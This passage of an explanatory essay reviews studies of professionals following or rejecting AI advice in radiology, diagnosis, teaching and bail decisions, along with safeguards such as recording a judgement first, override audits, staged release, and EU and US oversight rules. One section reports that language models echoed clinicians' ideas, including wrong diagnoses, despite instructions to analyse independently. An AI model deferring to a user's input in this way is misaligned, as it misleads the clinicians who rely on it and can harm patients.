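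The doctors rated the assistant highly for usefulness and satisfaction, which is understandable because it helped them on average. But high ratings don't show that they could recognise its mistakes. The cases were deliberately difficult, the comparison group had no reference materials, and one of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

Professionals can over-rely on AI and still make better decisions if the AI is usually right. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers followed the AI on 70 percent of the abnormalities it missed and 76 percent of its false alarms. Yet their area under the curve, which is the chance of rating a random abnormal case as more suspicious than a random normal one, rose from 68.9 to 90.0 percent. The AI disagreed with the reference standard in only 12 percent of cases, so its help with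 the others outweighed the mistakes that readers copied.

A radiography study from 2025 makes it possible to estimate how accurate an AI has to be for this to happen. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, feedback from the AI raised participants' accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.8 points when it was wrong. The gains and losses balance when the AI is right in

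4.8 / (13.4 + 4.8) ≈ 26 percent of cases

Students lost 9.6 points when the AI was wrong and gained 13.0 when it was right, so they would benefit on average if the AI were right more than about 42 percent of the time. These thresholds are low, but they give every mistake equal weight. An AI could improve the average while adding a few errors that kill patients.

An older experiment found much larger losses. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes how Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

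| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists did badly when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions did not come from a real AI, so the experiment measures how radiologists respond to advice labelled as AI. The errors came just after ten correct suggestions, so the experiment also shows a possible danger in building trust through a good track record. An experiment that varied the number of correct suggestions before the first error would show how much this mattered.

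Professionals can also be more suspicious of an AI than of a colleague. In breast screening, two radiologists often read each mammogram, either independently or one after the other. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested an AI as the first reader, with four radiologists as second readers. The radiologists' odds of overturning an incorrect opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI as from a human.

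The final decisions were nevertheless less accurate when the AI read first. The radiologists recognized errors better in that case, but the AI raised more false alarms than the human first readers did, and the radiologists did not correct enough of them to make up the difference. The researchers estimate that in an ordinary screening population, 20.8 percent of women would have to return for more tests when the AI read first, compared with 16.8 percent when a human did.

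### When professionals reject good advice

Rejecting good advice can be just as harmful. *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation* covers 500 brain scans that radiologists diagnosed with and without a language model, DeepSeek-R1. With the model, they corrected 104 wrong diagnoses and changed 24 right ones to wrong ones. Another 362 were right both times, so accuracy rose from 77 to 93 percent. If the radiologists had refused to change any diagnosis, they would have avoided the 24 new errors but left the other 104 uncorrected.

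Experts may be especially likely to refuse AI advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), 13 clinicians diagnosed 100 eardrum images, first alone and then, three months later, with an AI that got the main diagnosis right for 95 percent of them.

| Group | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI | Share of conflicting advice accepted |
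|---|---|---|---|
| 3 professors | 78.7% | 89.7% | 65.8% |
| 5 senior residents | 65.0% | 93.8% | 84.0% |
| 5 junior residents | 54.4% | 86.6% | 79.7% |

The professors scored highest without AI, but the senior residents overtook them with it. All three groups would have scored higher by copying the AI. The setting was unusually favorable to copying, because Yi and colleagues used only images that two specialists had agreed on, and the clinicians typically spent three seconds on each. The professors' doubts might have been more useful on less clear images, with more time and the patient's history. Some answers may also have changed simply because three months had passed.

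Professional tutors showed a similar tendency in *AI Knows Best?* (2025). With three of the display formats for the AI's suggestions, tutors answered incorrectly despite a correct suggestion more often than people recruited online did. The two groups did not differ significantly when the AI explained its suggestion in text.

Professionals sometimes accept one kind of advice and reject another. In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, three radiologists checked X-rays for intussusception, in which part of a child's bowel slides into the next part. This can cut off the blood supply and needs urgent treatment.

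| | Affected children detected | Unaffected children correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 49.7% | 77.1% |
| Radiologists with AI | 47.6% | 93.0% |
| AI alone | 81.7% | 81.7% |

The AI helped the radiologists clear healthy children but not find sick ones. Of every 100 affected children, the radiologists with AI found 48, while the AI alone would have found 82. A hospital that looked only at false alarms would consider the tool a success. Most of the reduction in false alarms came from one radiologist, who had raised many without the AI.

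Studies of language models show the same pattern. In a trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without access to a model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so physicians with access gained very little of the model's advantage.

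Physicians did better when their work with the AI was more structured. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 US physicians a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its analysis with theirs and point out disagreements. Physicians scored 85 percent when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82 percent when they wrote down their own first, compared with 75 percent using ordinary reference materials. The AI alone scored 87 percent (90 percent in the abstract), which was not significantly different from the score of either AI-assisted group.

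So the physicians got most of the benefit but did not add to it. This seems to be common. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone.

Professionals are sometimes right to reject an AI's advice. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested an AI on X-rays of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a disease that makes bones brittle. On 86 occasions at least five of the seven radiologists disagreed with the AI, and they were right on 76 of them. Most of the AI's errors in these disagreements were missed fractures. If the radiologists had deferred to the AI, some children's fractures would have gone untreated. These were majority disagreements, however, and a single radiologist's doubts are probably less reliable.

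Judges vary in the same way. According to the review *Man and machine* (2026), judges in one study followed the recommendations of a risk-assessment tool for defendants 70 percent of the time. In another study, of 62 judges, some outperformed an algorithm's recommendations, apparently by using relevant details the algorithm did not consider. The judges who did worse also used extra information, but less wisely. They were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although this did little to predict misconduct before trial. A rule that made overriding easier would improve decisions by the judges who outperformed the algorithm but worsen decisions by those who did not.

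### Recording one's own judgement first

Asking professionals to record a judgement before they see the AI's advice is one of the few safeguards with experimental support. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) tested this with trainee teachers at a Chinese university. The trainees read descriptions of classroom situations and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Of the 218 trainees in the main analysis, 148 saw AI recommendations. Each of them saw six that matched an expert panel's answer and six that contained a deliberate error.

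| Recommendation | Right answers, own judgement first | Right answers, AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Correct | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Judging first raised accuracy by 16.2 points when the AI was wrong and cost only one point when it was right. The benefit in practice depends on how often each happens. For an AI that is right half the time, as in this experiment, the average gain is

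0.5 × 16.2 − 0.5 × 1.0 = 7.6 points

For an AI that is right 90 percent of the time, it is

0.1 × 16.2 − 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.7 points

The single-point estimate of the loss is also very uncertain. The interval for correct advice includes a loss of about 12 points. If the advice were 90 percent accurate, a loss that large would make judging first harmful overall. Yan acknowledges that the experiment could not show that the two procedures are equally good when the advice is correct. Judging first could cause a loss because people may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have committed to.

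The trial by Everett and colleagues fits this calculation. Its AI usually gave good advice, and physicians who saw that advice first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who judged first (p = 0.026). The two groups' overall scores did not differ significantly. Judging first therefore makes more sense where an AI is often wrong, or where its rare errors do much more harm than the errors people make by rejecting good advice. Judging first may also protect the professional, given how mock jurors treated radiologists who read a scan before seeing the AI's result.

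The AI should not see the first judgement either. Everett and colleagues noticed that their AI tended to repeat the physician's ideas, despite instructions to analyse the case independently. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) then tested eight language models in 21 configurations on 61 published cases. Adding a clinician's list of possible diagnoses that lacked the correct one made the models less likely to include the correct diagnosis in their own lists, by an average of 5.4 percentage points.

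The accuracy lost to bad input varied widely, from 29.8 points for GPT-4o to almost nothing for Gemini 3 Pro. Good input from a clinician raised average accuracy by 20.4 points, though partly because the models copied the right diagnosis from the clinician's list. When Lopez and colleagues told three of the models that the clinician was uncertain, those models recovered the accuracy they had lost to bad input. A hospital could avoid the problem by storing the clinician's judgement separately until the AI has given its own, then comparing the two.

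### Other safeguards

Before buying a tool, a hospital can test it on its own past cases and show the results to the people who will use it. The hospital could use the overall accuracy to judge whether staff are likely to gain by following the tool more often. But staff need results for each kind of case to decide which advice to follow. In the fracture study, radiologists had more reason to doubt the AI when it found nothing than when it marked a fracture. In the ultrasound study, many of the errors involved a few features of the heart, such as unusually placed vessels.

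Training could cover patterns like these. The course in Pakistan taught physicians about language models in general, and they still followed planted errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped, and a warning about a particular tool's weaknesses might work better. A hospital could test this by warning half of its radiologists and comparing how often each half corrects the tool's known type of error. A useful warning would make radiologists reject more wrong advice without rejecting much more correct advice.

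Hospitals can also monitor overrides once a tool is in use. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, recommends recording each disagreement with the AI for later audit. Comparing the AI's advice with the patients' confirmed diagnoses would distinguish the two practitioners in the example, but the override rate alone would not.

| | Cannot tell good advice from bad | Can partly tell |
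|---|---|---|
| Share of rejected advice that was wrong | 10% | 57% |
| Share of followed advice that was wrong | 10% | 4.5% |

A hospital would have to check a sample of the advice staff followed as well as the advice they rejected, because auditing only the overrides would miss mistakes that everyone accepted. Kim and colleagues also suggest audits and feedback as ways to match physicians' confidence to a model's limits.

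Such an audit needs someone to compare groups of patients, because individual doctors find it hard to learn this from their own cases. In the second experiment by Vinas and colleagues, 118 physicians treated patients with a drug that did nothing, as 70 percent recovered with or without it. Although the physicians saw every outcome straight away, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 for patients whom the AI had labelled highly sensitive and 47.2 for the others, on a scale where the right answer was 0.

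There is less direct evidence for clear liability rules. *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a case study, examines whether clearer responsibility could help build trust, but more trust would not necessarily improve decisions. The content of a rule probably matters more than its clarity. A clear rule that punished every override of correct advice would encourage professionals to follow wrong advice too. A rule that based liability on whether they had good reasons at the time would give them less cause to defer automatically.

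Staged release limits the harm from errors that nobody has discovered yet. Suppose a regulator lets an AI write prescriptions for acne. A physician might approve every prescription in advance for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and check only a weekly sample after that. In the last two stages, the AI would go beyond decision support, because no physician would approve the prescription before the patient received it.

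The number of patients in each stage determines what a regulator can learn from it. If the first 100 prescriptions contain no serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3 percent

at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. After 500 without an error, the limit falls to about 0.6 percent. That may be reassuring for acne cream. It would be far too high for a tool that checks scans for bleeding in the brain, where one missed case in 200 could be fatal, so such a tool would need longer stages. The physicians' reviews must also be good enough to find errors, which the experiments with wrong advice give reason to doubt.

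### What the law requires of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many that advise professionals. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

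These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them from 2 August 2026 with an amending law that, according to the law firm Cooley, came into force on 27 July 2026. Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The National Law Review lists law enforcement, education and credit assessment among the stand-alone uses and medical devices among the products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also puts the Act's full effect in 2028.

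When the duties apply, a hospital could probably meet some of them without improving any decisions. The physicians in Pakistan had taken a course on evaluating AI output and were free to ignore the advice, but their scores still fell when it was wrong. To find out whether oversight is effective, as Article 14 requires, a hospital would have to measure how often its staff correct the system's errors and how often they reject its good advice.

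The main US federal rule on clinical decision software determines which products the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates as medical devices. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that gives recommendations to health professionals if it meets several conditions. One is that professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. Programs that analyse medical images do not qualify. The FDA explains in its guidance how it interprets these conditions. They concern the software's design and intended use, so software can meet them even if doctors never read the reasons it displays.
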